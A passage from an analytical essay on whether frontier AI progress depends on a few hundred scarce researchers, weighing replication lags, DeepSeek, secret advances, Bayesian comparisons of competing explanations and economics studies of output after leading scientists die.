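Fast replication is also compatible with field-level scarcity, as in the earlier example of 300 experts at six labs. Suppose each team in the five-team model would take ten times as long without its few experts. With them, the first success takes 4.8 months and the second follows six months later. If all the experts stopped working, the first success would take four years. We could not predict this slowdown from past lags, because the experts were working in every past case.

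The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, whose researchers mostly had no experience at American labs. Someone who believes key researchers are scarce can reply that DeepSeek must have had some of them. That could be true, but if anyone who succeeds counts as rare, no success can refute the claim. A real test requires a list of names made before the result. ByteDance's recruiter remembered a target list from 2024 with a few hundred names at most, which could serve this purpose. If most of R1's 18 core contributors were already on it, R1 is no evidence against scarcity across the field. If hardly any were, R1 shows that people whom recruiters had overlooked could do the work.

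### When a few months matter

Premise 1 also assumes that a lag of a few months is short, but that depends on what is at stake. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, so AI covers the second half of the capability scale in about the last three months. A rival three months behind at the end would be only halfway up the scale.

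Gan also gives an example in which two countries agree to pause AI development. The agreement holds only while the country that is behind would need at least 6.9 months to catch up by cheating. Catching up would take 12 months when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months after two years because both countries keep adding chips. A difference of a few months in what one side knows could decide whether the agreement survives. The payoffs and speeds are assumptions, so the threshold could easily be different.

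Some labs also think the length of the lead matters. In an article describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain if policymakers agreed. It also calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, so it can consider a lead of months important without attributing that lead to a few researchers.

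If getting a result months earlier is valuable, so are the researchers who make that possible, even when others could eventually do the same work. Anyone who calls those researchers indispensable needs to specify how long a delay their absence would have to cause.

### Advances missing from the count

Lists of fast replications leave out advances that nobody has matched yet. Suppose rivals match seven out of ten advances after an average of four months, but still haven't matched the other three after two years. Averaging only the matched advances gives a lag of four months. The average for all ten is at least (7 × 4 + 3 × 24) / 10 = 10 months.

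Secrecy can also bias the record in either direction, because outsiders can't count advances they don't know about. A lab may have found a cheaper way to train its models and kept it secret, and nobody would notice if rivals never matched it. Two labs may have privately reached the same result, in which case a real instance of independent discovery goes uncounted.

An example came in December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on cryptography. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government but kept the findings from the public, so nobody counting AI advances could have included them until the week of the statement.

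If both labs found the same weaknesses before either disclosed anything, this is the kind of case Premise 3 requires. But it is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses were the same, and the companies are not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". The statement also doesn't rule out that one team had heard the other was making progress. As with the Olympiad gold medals, even a perfect match would be evidence only against lab-level scarcity.

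### Three explanations for the same lag

Suppose a rival matches an advance within six months. There are three main explanations:

- Abundant ideas: many competent teams could have found the advance, and the rival found it separately.
- Mobile knowledge: the rival learned from the first lab through staff, conversation, papers or model outputs, including by distillation.
- Scarce people at every lab: only a few hundred people can do such work, and both labs employ some of them.

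Bayes' rule says how far the match should change our confidence in each. For an explanation H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the evidence, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E) is that chance averaged over all the explanations, weighted by their probabilities.

In this example with invented numbers, each explanation starts with a probability of one third. All three make a fast match likely. The chance of a match within six months is 80 per cent with abundant ideas, 75 per cent with mobile knowledge and 65 per cent with scarce people at every lab. The average is 73.3 per cent, so after a match the probability of abundant ideas rises to 0.80 × 0.333 / 0.733, or 36 per cent. Mobile knowledge ends at 34 per cent and scarce people at 30, so the match barely changes the probabilities.

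Other numbers would give other answers, but any that make a big difference are hard to defend. The match would count heavily against scarce people at every lab only if we had reason to expect labs that all have such people to match one another slowly. A long lag would be almost as uninformative. With the same numbers, a failure to match within six months would leave the probability of abundant ideas at 25 per cent, mobile knowledge at 31 per cent and scarce people at 44 per cent.

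A tenth short lag adds little to the evidence from the first, because the same labs, with much the same staff and the same ways of learning from each other, produced nearly all the matches in the record. If the lags were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds that ideas are abundant, as opposed to people being scarce, by about eight.

A short lag does count heavily against a fourth explanation, that only the first lab has the necessary people and its knowledge stays inside. If all four explanations start at 25 per cent, and a fast match has a 5 per cent chance under this one, then seeing a fast match lowers its probability to about 2 per cent.

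### Evidence that would separate them

The table starts with the chances after one short lag, then adds evidence that is more likely under some explanations than others. The chances are again only illustrative. The last row replaces the one above it.

| Evidence | Chance with abundant ideas | Chance with mobile knowledge | Chance with scarce people at every lab | Probabilities afterwards, in the same order |
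|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival matches within six months | 80% | 75% | 65% | 36%, 34%, 30% |
| Dated records show that both labs had the result before either could learn of the other's | 50% | 10% | 40% | 54%, 10%, 35% |
| A lab with ample compute but no experienced staff also matches it | 50% | 20% | 5% | 88%, 7%, 6% |
| Such a lab tries and does not match it | 50% | 80% | 95% | 39%, 12%, 49% |

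Dated internal records would test whether a short lag is due to knowledge moving between labs. Labs already keep such records in experiment logs and code histories. The records would need to show when a project began, why, and what had failed by then, as well as when it succeeded, because a team that succeeds before any public announcement may have started after hiring someone or hearing a rumour. A lab unwilling to publish its notes could let an outside auditor compare them with a rival's. It could also publish a hash of the notes, a short code calculated from their text, and release them years later to show that it had not changed them.

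Results that predate any disclosure, such as the Olympiad gold medals, are useful even without full records, because the announcement can't have helped produce them. But they don't help distinguish between ideas being abundant and every lab having some of the scarce people, so these two explanations are fairly close in the table's second row.

Only a lab with plenty of chips and none of the usual experts can separate the effect of chips from the effect of expertise. Few such labs exist, since a company that can afford the chips can generally afford the experts too. Meta had the chips in early 2025, but it also had many capable researchers. A fair test would need a list of experts drawn up beforehand, as with DeepSeek. It would also have to count companies that bought chips, tried to train a competitive model and gave up, though such companies seldom announce that they failed.

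### After the death of a leading scientist

A more direct test of whether a field needs certain people is to see what happens when it loses them. Economists have done this for the academic life sciences by studying what happened after active scientists died.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, and 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools. They compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had survived. After the death, a coauthor's output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was 12 per cent for coauthors whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's. Coauthors at the same institution lost no more than those far away, and losing a scientist with connections to funding panels was no worse than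 losing one without. The economists concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

This is evidence that leading scientists make other people more productive, though the effect on each person is modest. The study covers coauthors with faculty posts of their own, so it doesn't measure what happened to the dead scientist's students and staff, who are more like the colleagues a star researcher would leave behind at an AI lab. It also can't show whether other scientists filled the gap.

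Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin did look at the others in a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They examined the deaths of 452 scientists, some sudden and some after long illness. Using software that groups papers by content, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been active and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. They excluded the leading scientists' own papers.

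| Papers published in the subfield | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| In total | +5.2% |

Past collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the smaller rise among everyone else outweighed the large fall in their output. The margin of error on the total change runs from roughly −1 to +11 per cent, so the subfields may not have grown, but they almost certainly didn't shrink by much, apart from the loss of the dead scientist's own work.

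The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the new papers came from scientists who had done little work in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Deliberate obstruction is unlikely to have kept them out, because only three of the 452 scientists who died had sat on federal grant panels in their last five years, and only another three had edited journals.

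These results count against the idea that a scientific field depends on any one leader. They are much weaker evidence about whether it depends on a few hundred leaders together. The newcomers did not publish more in total than before, so their papers in the dead scientist's subfield replaced work elsewhere. A field that loses one person can draw replacements from neighbouring fields, but this would be much harder if those fields had lost their best people at the same time. The study also measures papers and citations, which don't show how much a death delayed a particular discovery.

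The mechanism may not carry over to AI either. Outsiders entered these subfields partly because a dominant figure had gone, whereas AI labs already rush to copy whatever the leader does. Azoulay and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to industrial research, and that insiders are more likely to take over where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Their separate results for subfields with many clinical trials, the most expensive kind of work in their data, were similar but imprecise. A biologist with a new idea can apply for a grant and enter a neighbouring subfield within a year or two, but someone with an idea for pretraining may need thousands of chips to test it, and would probably have to ask for them at one of the labs that already employ the experts.
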